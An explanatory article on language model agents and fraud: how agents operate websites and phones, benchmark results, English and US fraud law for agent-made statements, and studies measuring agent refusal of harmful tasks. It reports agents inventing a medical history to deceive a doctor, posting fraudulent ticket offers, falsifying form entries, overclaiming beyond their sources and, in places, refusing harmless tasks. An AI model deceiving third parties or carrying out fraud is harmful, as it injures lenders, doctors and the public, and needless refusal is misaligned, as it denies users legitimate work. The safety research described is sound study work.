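# Fraud, market manipulation and service overload by language model agents

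## How a language model operates a website

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions, follow instructions and write code. In their first years of public use, these models produced text, and people took any action themselves. Developers have since connected them to web browsers, phones and other software. An agent is a language model that uses tools like these to pursue a goal, choosing and carrying out a series of actions. It can open an account, fill in a form, apply for credit, buy a ticket or place a trade.

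People commit fraud, manipulate prices and deliberately flood online services through those same forms and buttons, so agents can be involved in all three, in ways that are easy to confuse. A person may knowingly use an agent to commit fraud. An agent may make a false statement in pursuit of its goal without being told to. An agent working for an honest user may itself be deceived by a fraudulent site or message. The underlying mechanism is the same in each case, so a harmless errand is enough to illustrate it.

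### The loop

Suppose a woman who has just moved asks an agent to open an account for her at the public library. She gives it her name, email address, date of birth and new postal address. Nobody has prepared the agent for the registration form on the library's website.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a study of seven browsing agents, describes the usual parts of an agent as the model, a set of tools for acting on the browser, and a system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions placed before the user's request. Ordinary software connects these parts. It first captures the page and passes it to the model with the user's request.

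A model can receive a web page as a picture or as text. The agent in *Qwen-CUA* (2026) receives only screenshots and acts by mouse and keyboard. Other agents receive the browser's outline of the page, the Document Object Model, in which the library's form is a list of labelled boxes and buttons. Browsers also prepare a related outline, the accessibility tree, for the screen readers that blind people use. Many agents combine a picture with text, and *SAFEARENA* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) ran its tests on a platform that provides both.

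The model then replies with a short line naming an action, such as clicking at a given point, typing some text or scrolling down. The surrounding software carries out the action, captures the new state of the page and gives the model another turn. To fill in a form, for example, the model might click the box marked "First name" in one turn and type the name in the next.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, a study of agents on real phones, write a single turn like this:

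$$a_t = \pi(p,\; x_t,\; g,\; a_{t-k}, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

Here π is the model, p the system prompt, x_t the current screenshot and g the user's goal. The remaining terms are the last k actions, and a_t is the resulting action. The loop ends when the model chooses a special action, "finished", with a message describing the outcome. The formula doesn't require a complete plan before the first click, so the agent can start on a form it has no script for. But apart from the prompt and goal, the model has only the current screenshot and a short list of past actions, so it may no longer see a condition that appeared twelve screens ago.

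### When the form returns an error

The agent presses "Create account", and the page reloads with a red error message that the address is not in the library's district. No programmer foresaw this or needed to, because the message appears in the next screenshot and the model uses it to choose its next action.

The agent may find that it left out the flat number and correct the entry. It may open the library's help page and learn that new buildings take a few weeks to enter the register, and that residents can bring a tenancy agreement to the desk instead. It may stop and ask the woman. Or it may try neighbouring addresses until the form accepts one, which completes the errand but leaves the library's records with a false statement that nobody asked for.

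Which of these happens depends a good deal on the model. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) gave agents 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim through an old-fashioned portal, and a simulated user they could question when evidence was missing. The agents, built on models from the first half of 2026, clicked and typed competently, but they often guessed when they should have asked, skipped checks, and spent under 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports better behavior from a newer model, which fills routine gaps from context, asks a focused question when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user on consequential decisions. It should therefore ask about an address that determines whether someone may join.

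### Four ways to open the account

The woman's errand does not need an agent. She could pay someone to fill in the form, or use a scripted bot, a program that repeats fixed steps and fails when the page changes in a way its author did not foresee. If the library offered an official programming interface, or API, a set of commands that a site's owner publishes for other software, an agent could skip the page. It would send one message with her details in named fields and get back an account number or an error code.

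| Method | Does well | Fails when | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | Repeats one known form quickly and exactly | The form changes, or a box calls for an answer in free text | Many near-identical requests, often at regular intervals |
| Paid worker | Copes with any page meant for people, and with questions | The volume is large, or attention slips | Human typing and mouse movement; messages and payments between worker and employer |
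| Agent on the visible interface | Copes with unfamiliar pages and unexpected errors | The task is long, a guess goes wrong, or the site blocks automation | Visits from an ordinary browser, with unusual typing and scrolling; sometimes a digital signature |
| Agent on an official interface | Submits exact data with no page to misread | The owner offers no interface, or leaves out the function | An access key in the owner's log, tied to an account |

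These methods handle the red error line quite differently. If a bot's author did not plan for the error, the bot either stops or continues and records an account that does not exist. The worker and the agent on the visible interface can both read the line and respond to it. An agent on the official interface gets a code, which helps only if the library has documented what the code means and offers a command for the next step.

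Sun and colleagues point out that an agent using official interfaces can reach only what the provider has authorised, whereas an agent that operates the screen can reach nearly everything an ordinary user can. For example, the web version of Douyin, the Chinese short-video service, has no direct messages, but its phone app does, and a phone agent can use them. The site's owner also has less control over an agent that operates the screen. A library that dislikes what a program does through its official interface can withdraw the program's access key, but a program that uses the public website has no key to withdraw.

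A website can still look at how a visitor behaves. Wang and colleagues built a test website and had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on it. The technical description each browser sends helped little, because several agents shared the same one. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished the agents from the students and from each other. A classifier that used these signals recognised all seven agents. The commercial bot detection of Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, caught one. Most sites probably don't use these signals yet, and Wang and colleagues warn that later agents may behave more like people.

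A cryptographic signature would be a simpler way for honest operators to prove who they are. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, according to PPC Land, a news site on online advertising, though many of the tools that site owners use to count visitors do not yet read the signature. Signing is also voluntary, so it does not help identify operators who choose not to sign.

### What is old and what is new

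Automated sign-ups are much older than language models. Around 2000, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University devised the CAPTCHA, a distorted word that visitors have to type out, because scripts were opening free email accounts at Yahoo in bulk. Thieves have also long used scripts for card testing, in which they make small purchases with stolen card numbers to learn which still work. Ticket touts used scripts so heavily that in 2016 the United States passed the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, which targets software that gets round sellers' purchase limits. Wang and colleagues also list spam and denial of service (making a service unavailable by using up its capacity) among the established uses of bots, and cite a count in which bots of all kinds made up 51% of web traffic in 2024.

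None of that required a program that could understand a page, and much of it still does not. A script is faster and more reliable than an agent at repeating one step on one page a million times.

An agent needs no preparation for a particular website. The woman could use the same request for any library in the country, while a bot's author has to write a new script for each form and repair it after each redesign. An agent can fill a box headed "Why would you like to join?" with a sensible answer, and a different one every time. It can keep going through hundreds of steps. If a librarian writes back about the address, the agent can reply. In one of the phone tests, an agent conversed with an online doctor and answered dishonestly. This work used to need a paid person. Agents therefore mostly expand the range of jobs that software can do, and do much less to increase the number of requests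 it can send, which was already easy to increase.

### How capable agents are in late 2026

Agents now do better than people on short tasks. The best-known test, OSWorld, consists of tasks on a real desktop computer that take a person about two minutes. In the original 2024 evaluation, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). An agent in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (November 2026) reached 93.5% on the revised version. On phones, specialised agents have reached saturation on the simpler, single-app tasks of AndroidWorld, a common test, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026).

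Agents do worse on longer tasks, though the gap is closing fast. The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page describes two scores. The completion rate is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. Only the completion rate matters for the library errand, because a form with one wrong field out of ten won't open an account. In June 2026 the best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks. By early December the top entry on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, a run of Claude Opus 5, had completed 44.33%, with a partial score of 77.67%.

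That leaderboard does not yet list the newest models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports partial scores of 89.3% for that model and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra on the offline portion of OSWorld 2.1, an updated version of the benchmark. These scores are not completion rates, and because the versions differ, they are not exactly comparable with the leaderboard's figures. Still, the best completion rate today is very likely well above 44%.

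Agents' speed has also changed. A 2025 study cited in *cua-speedrun* (2026) found that agents were slower than people on the original OSWorld tasks. OpenAI now reports that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0. Sun and colleagues found that a small open model took 58.2 seconds per phone task, while people took 78 seconds on average.

Agents score lower on live websites, partly because sites try to block bots. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sent agents to 144 real sites to make purchases, book appointments and submit applications, and blocked the final request so that no order went through. The best model completed 33.3% of 153 tasks in April. Some agents chose to stop before the last step or refused a harmless request, while others encountered the sites' defences against bots. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) objects that failures on live sites do not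 separate what the agent could not do from what the site did not allow. On the test website of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, all seven agents completed every task, typically within three minutes, including a flight booking with date pickers and drop-down menus.

*EverydayBench* (2026), from November, reports 54.55% for the strongest agent on 77 live-web tasks. That is not a simple improvement on April's figure, because many of the tasks call for research and a written result, which an agent can do poorly even if it is quite good at filling in forms. The strongest agents most often lost points by claiming more than their sources supported.

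### How widely people use them

*AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that agents sent 2.6 times as many requests in October 2026 as in September, and about eight times as many as in August, to sites protected by the bot-detection firm HUMAN Security. Most of the rise came from Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on September 8 and that can fill in forms, book travel and pay at checkout. Muse sent 59% of October's agent requests. By late October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up, and about a quarter of them used it on any given day. In June, by HUMAN Security's count, the largest source of agent requests was Perplexity's Comet browser, with 47.6%, but its share had fallen to 3.6% by October.

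People mostly use these agents to look things up. In Rijo's account of the October data, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% reached a checkout. Checkout requests roughly doubled during the month, but total agent traffic grew faster, so the share of requests that reached a checkout fell.

Agents are also still a small part of automated traffic. Bots of every kind, including search-engine crawlers, sent 57.6% of web requests in June, according to Cloudflare. IBM's *The web's top user?* reports this figure with some caution about what it means. Before the autumn surge, HUMAN Security measured millions of agent requests a month, while its systems handled trillions of interactions a week. Even a hundredfold increase since then would leave agents well behind crawlers and scrapers.

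## What counts as fraud when software makes the statement

An agent that applies for a loan makes statements on a form, such as the applicant's name, employer and income. If the income figure is too high, the lender has received a false statement, but whether anybody has committed fraud depends on who knew what. Fraud law developed to deal with people who lie to other people. An agent can now make the false statement or receive it, and legislators and courts have dealt much more thoroughly with false statements made to software than with those made by it.

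### The elements of the offence

Under section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006*, the main fraud statute of England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain, cause someone a loss or expose someone to a risk of loss. The representation must be wrong or misleading, and the person making it must know that it is, or that it "might be". Someone who writes down an income figure knowing that it may be wrong can therefore meet the knowledge requirement.

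According to the Home Office's *Fraud Act 2006* (2006), a set of official notes on the statute, fraud does not require a gain or loss to occur. Gain and loss mean money or other property. A loan applicant who inflates her income has committed the offence even if the lender notices the false figure and turns her down. The maximum sentence is ten years. A representation can also be implied. A person who pays by credit card implies that she has authority to use it, and if she has none, it doesn't matter whether the shop believes her.

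The American wire fraud statute centres on the scheme. Under the U.S. Code's *Fraud by wire, radio, or television* (2023), a person commits the offence by devising a scheme to defraud, or to get money or property by false pretences, and then sending an interstate or foreign electronic communication to carry it out. The statute also covers a person who "causes" the communication, which includes someone who has software send it. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

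### Whether a machine can be deceived

A problem with machines partly shaped the 2006 Act. Under the earlier Theft Acts, prosecutors had to prove deception, meaning that the defendant had made somebody believe something false. In *Davies v Flackett* (1973), an English court doubted that a machine could be deceived, because it has no mind.

*Fraud* (2002), a report by the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, described how the law then treated people who tricked machines. A person who tricked a machine into handing over goods was normally guilty of theft. A person who tricked it into providing a service, for example by paying an internet provider's website with someone else's card details, might have committed no offence. Prosecutions could also fail when the person tricked was a shop assistant. The card issuer pays the shop even if the card is stolen, and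 assistants seldom wonder whether the customer is authorised to use it. The House of Lords had nonetheless treated such assistants as deceived, but a defendant could be acquitted if the assistant told the court that she would have taken the card anyway.

The Commission considered extending "deception" to cover machines but found this too artificial. It compared a person who puts a foreign coin into a vending machine with one who opens the machine with a screwdriver. Both steal the contents, and it would be absurd for guilt to depend on whether the coin was a "misrepresentation". The Commission recommended a fraud offence defined by what the defendant represents and intends, and a separate offence of obtaining services dishonestly, neither of which requires anyone to be deceived.

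Parliament enacted both and added section 2(5), which the Commission had thought unnecessary. Under that subsection, a representation may count as made if someone submits it to a "system or device" that handles communications, even if no person takes part at the other end. The Home Office gave the example of a chip-and-PIN machine. The wording also covers a lender's automated form, and very probably an agent that reads messages for its user.

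The question of whether a computer can be deceived has hardly come up in American criminal law. CYB3RCRIM3 (2007), a blog on computer crime, suggests this is because US statutes punish people for using a computer as a tool to commit fraud, so no court has to decide it.

Suing for compensation is harder, because a claimant in the civil wrong of deceit must show that the false statement had an effect. In *Renault v Fleetpro* (2007), the carmaker sued a company that had abused a discount scheme for airline pilots by ordering 217 cars through it. Once someone had entered an order, Renault's computer system processed it from there. SCL's *Lying to the Computer* reports that the judge saw no objection in principle to holding someone liable for lying to a machine. Renault still lost because it had profited from the extra sales, according to Pinsent Masons' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying,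 rules High Court*.

A much larger case has since shown how hard the civil test can be to meet. Between 2012 and 2015 the Danish tax authority, SKAT, paid about £1.4 billion on more than 4,000 invalid claims for dividend tax refunds. In October 2025 the Commercial Court dismissed SKAT's claims at trial in *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP and others* (2025). The judge found that SKAT had not received most of the misstatements it complained of, and that the misstatements had not misled it into paying. SKAT's controls were "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent", and traders had exploited them.

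*Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), the law firm Dechert's analysis of the ruling, explains that in English law a computer system can "rely" on a statement only if its owner designed it on the basis that whoever supplies the input is vouching for its truth. SKAT offered no evidence of such a design, and its largely automated process paid anyone who submitted the right form. The Court of Appeal will hear the case in March 2027.

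The ruling does not weaken section 2, under which a prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone relied on the lie. To convict a lying loan applicant, the prosecutor would need to prove what she stated, knew and intended. The ruling matters to a lender that lets a language model decide on loans, because to win damages for deceit it would have to show that its system depended on the applicant's income figure. That may be difficult when nobody can fully explain why the model approved the loan. The lender could still sue for the debt under the loan contract.

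### Who lied, and who could be liable

In **directed fraud**, a person knowingly uses an agent to commit the fraud. The user is liable, much as if she had typed the lie herself. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, treats this as the straightforward case and describes the related doctrine of innocent agency, under which a person who gets an unwitting helper to perform a criminal act is guilty as the perpetrator. In an old English case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she innocently passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder. Since a language model is not a person, a court may not need the doctrine and could treat the model as a tool, like a typewriter.

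The software's supplier may also be liable. Under the 2006 Act, it is an offence to make or supply a program knowing that it is designed or adapted for use in fraud, or intending it to be used for fraud. A person who sells an agent built to submit false applications would probably commit this offence. The developer of a general-purpose model, who neither knows of the fraud nor intends it, would not commit it.

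**Unprompted deception** is a false statement that an agent makes to reach a goal, without being told to. For example, a phone agent invented a medical history for an online doctor. The user is criminally liable only if she herself had a guilty mind. The business that deployed the agent, or its developer, may have to pay compensation.

A **deceived agent** works for an honest user and falls for a fraudulent site or message. The fraudster is liable, and the user is normally the victim.

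### Five cases

Suppose a man who earns £31,000 a year tells his agent to apply for a loan and to give his income as £48,000. This is directed fraud, and every element is present. He knows the figure is false and intends to obtain money with it. He may plan to repay the loan, but he still seeks a gain and exposes the lender to a risk it has not agreed to take. It is fraud even if only software reads the form.

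Suppose he says only "get this loan approved". The agent finds that the lender requires an income of at least £45,000 and enters £48,000. The lender faces the same risk, but this is unprompted deception, and the man's guilt depends on what he knew. If he notices the figure on the finished form and approves it, he has adopted the lie. If he never looks, a prosecutor must prove that he knew the statement might be untrue. A vague awareness that language models make things up is probably not enough. The prosecutor's case would be much stronger if he had caught the same agent inflating his pay on an earlier application.

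He could also commit fraud later. Section 3 of the Act covers a person who dishonestly fails to disclose something he has a legal duty to disclose, and the Home Office notes that a contract's terms can create such a duty. If his loan agreement obliges him to correct errors, and he discovers the £48,000 a week later and says nothing to keep the money, his silence may be fraud even though the application was not.

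An agent that misreads a payslip, for example by mistaking a running total for a month's pay, may send the lender the same false figure as an agent that lies. Nobody knows the figure is false, so there is no fraud. Nor is this unprompted deception, because the falsehood was not a means to the goal. The agent would have entered the correct figure if it had read the payslip correctly. We can test for this without deciding whether a model "knows" anything, and the record of the run is often enough, since it may contain both the image of the payslip and what the agent then typed. The lender may still have a civil remedy, because English law can allow a party to undo a contract that rests on an innocent misstatement.

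In the fourth case, a woman sends her agent to buy boots and it pays a shop that does not exist. The agent was deceived, and whoever set up the shop committed fraud by posting the false offer, even if no human customer ever read it. If she could find that person and sue for deceit, she would have to show that the offer influenced her agent. That should be easier than it was for SKAT, because an agent told to buy boots pays a shop because it offers boots.

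In the last case, a user gives an agent her password for a site whose terms forbid automated access. The agent tells no obvious lie, but logging in arguably implies that the visitor is the account holder. In 2002 the Law Commission took that view of an outsider who used a subscriber's password to get paid information for free. Here, however, the account holder has agreed, and only the site's permission is missing. This is fraud under section 2 only if there is dishonesty and an intended gain or loss of money or property. Otherwise, it may still break the site's terms and lead to a dispute over delegated access. If she shares the login to get a paid service without paying, the offence of obtaining services dishonestly may apply.

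### The liability-gap argument

The second case, in which the agent invents the figure and its user never looks, is the basis of a broader argument that agents leave a gap in the law:

1. Fraud requires a guilty mind.
2. A language model has no mind that the law recognises.
3. The user gave a lawful instruction and did not know that the agent would lie.
4. The developer did not foresee the lie.
5. Therefore a lie has cost somebody money and nobody is responsible.

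Krook presents a strong version of the problem, in which a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people through a freelance website for the physical work. Some of these workers may not know they are part of a scheme, and the user is shocked to learn of it. Krook considers the liability of four parties (user, agent, developer and hired worker) in five scenarios like this one. Of the 20 results, Krook finds clear liability in one, liability that depends on facts such as knowledge or negligence in ten, and no liability in nine.

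That count overstates the liability gap. Five of the nine results are for the agent itself, which cannot be liable in any scenario. And a scenario contains a gap only if none of the four parties is liable.

**The guilty mind.** Premise 1 is true of criminal fraud and of deceit, which requires that the speaker know the statement is false or not care whether it is true. But negligence and breach of contract require no dishonesty. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a legal statement on harms caused by AI. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce concluded that existing private law can largely deal with these harms, and that a person can be liable for an AI system's false statement after adopting it, authorising it or presenting it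 as their own. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026) reports that a business cannot escape liability merely because a chatbot produced the falsehood.

The Taskforce's statement is not law, though English judges have adopted some of its earlier statements. It covers only private law, and only harm that nobody caused deliberately, as Whittaker (2026) explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*. It therefore answers the claim that victims have no remedy, but does not settle who, if anyone, has committed a crime.

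Some scholars would give up premise 2. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) cites proposals to attribute intentions to software and judge it by objective standards, and argues that the duty to act honestly is highly relevant to systems that can already deceive people. Krook objects that punishment would achieve little. If the law punished a single running copy of a model, its user could open a new chat, and punishing the whole model would penalise every copy that had done nothing wrong.

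Recognising the model as a legal person might also help defendants more than victims. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline liable. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) calls the argument predictable and warns against encouraging it.

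The argument depends mostly on premise 3, about the user's ignorance, which is most open to challenge on recklessness. In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system write to investors unsupervised. The system learns that false statements bring in more money, and sends them. The relevant offence, under the Financial Services Act 2012, covers false statements made recklessly as well as knowingly. The company was reckless if it was aware of a risk that the statements were false and unreasonably took that risk. The Commission thinks this may be hard to prove, because the company did not know of any particular statement and may have considered falsehoods highly unlikely. A prosecutor must usually also find a natural person whose state of mind counts as the company's.

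That seems right for a first incident in a carefully tested system. It is much less convincing if the company rewards the system for sales, never samples its letters and has already received complaints. Choosing not to check may not be a defence. Krook notes that wilful ignorance might count as a guilty mind in a hired worker who asks no questions, and the same reasoning should apply to a user.

Agency law, which governs people (agents) who act for others (principals), offers another way to hold the user liable. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes vicarious liability, under which a principal is liable for harm an agent does within the scope of their relationship, from negligent supervision, under which the principal is liable for failing to train or oversee the agent. Vicarious liability is hard to apply to software because it normally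 requires the agent to have committed a wrong, and the law does not treat software as able to commit one. Negligent supervision avoids this problem because the wrong is the principal's own carelessness.

**The developer's foresight.** Premise 4 is weaker than it looks, at least in a negligence claim. The Law Commission gives the example of a well-tested household robot that injures an infant, and nobody can establish why. Even a very small risk can be reasonably foreseeable, and the claimant does not have to show that anyone could have predicted the exact mechanism. The developer's better defence is that it took all reasonable precautions. On that point, *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that developers have so far trained models mainly around the relationship between provider and user, and have paid less attention to third parties such as the lender. It also suggests that courts may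 one day hold developers liable for concealing from third parties that they are dealing with an AI agent, or whom the agent works for.

A fairly narrow gap remains in criminal law. If a dishonest mortgage broker inflates a client's income without telling her, the client is innocent and the broker can go to prison. If a language model agent does the same thing, the client is still innocent and there is no broker, so nobody has committed a crime, though the lender may well recover its money.

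Krook's case of an untraceable user raises a separate problem, which is finding the user. A person who orders a fraud while hiding behind false details is guilty under existing law.

The Law Commission points out that the law already leaves some harms without a liable person, and that the important question is whether a particular gap defeats the purposes of civil or criminal liability. Deterrence is probably the strongest reason for concern. Prosecuting one broker may deter others, but with agents the law has to deter the people who build and use them. Krook would impose strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, on users who take risks that are common knowledge, and would make it an offence to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards. Depending on how Parliament drafted it, strict liability might also catch an applicant whose agent misread a payslip.

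Even without reform, the words "might be" may cover some users who never check what their agents submit. As it becomes better known that agents invent figures to get forms accepted, these users will find it harder to claim that the possibility had not occurred to them.

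## Whether agents carry out fraudulent tasks or refuse them

A person who tells an agent to lie on a loan application is liable for the lie, but the agent may not comply, because developers train most commercial language models to decline harmful requests. If the man who earns £31,000 asks his agent to enter £48,000, the agent may type the figure or refuse to help with a false application. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how often agents comply or refuse. The results differ enormously between models, and the rates are easy to misread.

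### Completion, refusal and plain failure

Tests made up of harmful tasks measure both the completion rate and the refusal rate, which is the share of tasks an agent declines because it recognises harm. The two may not add up to 100%, because an agent can also get lost in a menu, run out of steps, or announce that it has finished when it hasn't. A completion rate of 10% may therefore belong to an agent that refuses nine frauds in ten, or to one that attempts every fraud but is bad at using websites. Better general skills will make the second agent more dangerous, but not necessarily the first.

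In early 2025, Tur and colleagues gave five models 250 harmful tasks on replicas of a forum, a shop, a shop's management system and a code-sharing site. Llama 3.2 completed few of the harmful tasks, but it refused only 11.4% of them and also did badly on harmless tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 64% of the harmful tasks and did reasonably well on the harmless ones.

To separate skill from restraint, they gave every harmful task a harmless twin that needs nearly the same clicks. In one pair, the agent uses a shop's contact form to send the owner either a threat or a thank-you note. Their normalised safety score counts only the pairs in which the agent managed the harmless task:

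$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{pairs in which the agent completed both tasks}}{\text{pairs in which it completed the harmless task}}$$

GPT-4o scored 31.7%, meaning that when it could do the harmless task, it also did the harmful counterpart about 68% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55.0%. The study is better known for a cruder measure, that GPT-4o completed 34.7% of the harmful tasks, but it also gives 22.8% for the same model. The higher figure seems to come from a language model that judged recordings of the runs, and the lower one from automatic checks of the result.

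The same confusion can make agents look safer on hard tasks than they are. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 375 harmful tasks of varying length, using simulated tools. Several agents refused more of the longest tasks than of the shortest. Ma and colleagues attribute this to planning failures that looked like refusals, rather than better judgement.

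### Fifty tasks on a real phone

The most realistic evidence is probably the June 2026 phone study by Sun and colleagues. They drew 144 cases from six laws and regulations on the use of apps and 34 official disclosures of violations. They adapted these cases to 27 everyday apps with a language model's help, then reviewed 2,400 candidate instructions by hand and kept 1,381. Online fraud and scams, such as impersonating customer service or offering fake investments, made up 11.5% of the original cases. The rest covered harassment, false information, fake reviews and other violations. Some of these, such as posts that discourage marriage, break content rules that many countries do not have. The study's overall rates therefore cover all these violations, not only fraud.

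In the test that needed the fewest resources, the researchers showed each model a phone's home screen with each of the 1,381 instructions and recorded whether it responded with an action or a refusal. The results give some evidence of whether models hold back, but not of whether they can complete the tasks.

For 144 of the instructions, the researchers carried out the task themselves and saved every screen and action. They then showed the model the screens one at a time and checked whether it chose the recorded action. An agent that takes a different but valid route fails this test, so the test understates what agents can do.

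Finally, the researchers ran 50 of the 144 tasks on a physical phone with live apps, allowing each agent 30 steps. A person had to approve each action before the phone executed it. If the next tap would have sent a scam message or published an abusive comment, the researchers recorded the tap and blocked it. Someone then judged each run by comparing its record with a written description of the completed task. For tasks that repeat an action many times, two repetitions counted as success. All the instructions were in plain language, with no attempt to trick the model into bypassing its safeguards.

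| Model | Refused at the first step, all 1,381 tasks | Refused at the first step, fraud only | Completed on the phone | Refused on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.9% | 41.7% | 6% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 1.4% | 86% | 14% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 7.5% | 2.8% | 78% | 20% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% | 0% | 78% | 0% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0% | 0% | 96% | 0% |

AutoGLM-Phone, an open model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI built for operating phones, completed 48 of the 50 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43 and refused the other seven. GPT-5.4 completed three, refused 38 and failed at nine, so its low completion rate is mostly due to refusals. GUI-Owl refused none of the tasks and failed at 22% of them.

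All three commercial models refused more often over a whole run on the phone than at the first step, with GPT-5.4's refusal rate rising from 37.9% to 76%. The different sets of tasks may explain part of the increase, but a test of only the first response probably understates how often an agent will eventually stop. The whole runs covered a small sample of 50 tasks, and only about six of those were frauds if the mix was the same as in the original cases.

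### Why fraud gets past more easily than abuse

Sun and colleagues call a harmful task covert when its steps look like ordinary use and the harm lies in the content and the purpose behind it. Unlike an instruction to insult somebody, where the harm is explicit, an instruction to send a stranger a friendly message and a contact address might be the start of a romance scam or might just be friendly.

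Most of the commercial agents were much worse at refusing covert tasks. At the first step, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of harassment tasks and 1.4% of frauds, and Seed 2.0 Pro refused 11.5% and 2.8%. GPT-5.4 was the exception, refusing 51.3% and 41.7%. Nearly every agent was also more successful at fraud than at any other category on the recorded paths, where Gemini completed 52% of the fraud tasks and GUI-Owl 68%. Many of these frauds consist of sending a message or posting contact details, which phone agents do well because honest users ask for the same actions. Organised false reporting and fake reviews were harder because they require navigating longer menus.

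Some acts become harmful only through repetition. A single like on a video is harmless, as is one customer's report of a dishonest seller, but thousands of likes to order are fake traffic, and a flood of reports against a competitor is sabotage. A model that evaluates each tap separately will find nothing to refuse. It has to detect the quantity from the instruction or from its record of past actions, which is often short.

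Failure to recognise covert harm only partly explains why agents carry out these tasks. Sun and colleagues gave models the same 144 tasks, with the screenshot and system prompt unchanged, but asked whether each task was harmful instead of telling them to do it. Qwen3.5-Plus judged 93.1% of the tasks harmful, but when told to carry them out, it refused only 2.2% at the first step. GUI-Owl judged 68.8% harmful and refused none. It was not simply calling everything harmful, because it judged all 144 tasks in a harmless control group to be harmless. Even GPT-5.4 recognised 96.5% as harmful but refused only 37.9%.

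Ma and colleagues found a similar gap. The models they tested rated the harmful tasks as harmful more than 99% of the time beforehand, but Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only about 39% of them when it had to choose its own tools. When the researchers told it which tool to use at each step, its refusal rate rose to 78%. Planning seems to interfere with the model's judgement about whether a task is harmful.

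Sun and colleagues looked for the cause inside two small open models. They identified the artificial neurons that respond more strongly to harmful questions than to harmless ones, and found that these neurons were much less active when the model had to carry out a harmful task than when it had to judge one. They offer two explanations but don't settle which is right. Later training to operate screens may have weakened the models' safety training, or safety training based on questions and answers may not carry over to taps and clicks. The neurons do affect refusals. Boosting them raised GUI-Owl's refusal rate from zero to about 65%, but lowered its score on ordinary phone tasks from 61.2% to 57.4%.

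A simpler remedy is to have another model read the instruction before the agent starts. A very small model used this way caught all 144 harmful tasks, but it also flagged 11.1% of the harmless ones, and few people would keep an assistant that refused harmless tasks that often.

### A lie that nobody requested

In a case study separate from their main tests, Sun and colleagues told a phone agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 to make a restricted purchase. The agent invented a medical history, an online doctor accepted it, and the purchase went through. The main tests covered nine other models.

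The agent lied without being prompted to complete the purchase, but the purchase itself was already misuse by the user. An agent might also lie for an honest user when an ordinary errand gets stuck, which is a concern, though we can't tell from one run how often that happens.

The case study also shows that GPT-5.4's good record does not hold for all tasks. GPT-5.4 refused none of the study's shopping tasks, and in a social media task it posted fraudulent ticket offers and wrote a message tailored to a particular target. An agent may therefore carry out most of one set of harmful tasks even if it refuses three quarters of another.

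### When the instruction looks harmless

Unlike the phone tasks, the 300 computer tasks in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) have entirely harmless instructions, and the harm appears only once the agent is at work. In about half of them, the agent meets a trap that endangers its own user, such as a fake login page. In the others, the agent itself does the damage, and 19 of these tasks involve fraud or forgery.

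Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the harmful result in eight of the 19 tasks (42.1%) and Claude Opus 4.5 in six (31.6%). All six open-weight agents, which are built on models that anyone can download and run, did so in all 19. These figures are a little higher than a user would see in one attempt, because Ding and colleagues ran every task three times and counted it as harmful if any run produced the harmful result. They also measured refusals separately from success, and the open-weight agents never refused. When the researchers reworded the instructions to state the harmful aim openly, harmful results became much less common, which suggests that the agents relied heavily on the wording of the request.

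When the Claude models refused, they nearly always did so at the first step, before most of the evidence had appeared on screen. Once they had started a task, they rarely reconsidered. *AgentAbstain* (2026) notes that an older test called AgentHarm, with refusal rates of 48% to 85%, measured only this initial decision.

Agents can also refuse a task after starting it. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, 74.8% of GPT-5's refusals came after it had begun the task. GPT-5 carried out about 14% of the harmful steps on average, compared with 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which seldom stopped once it had started. Being able to stop partway is important for fraud because the detail that reveals the fraud is often on the fourth or fifth screen.

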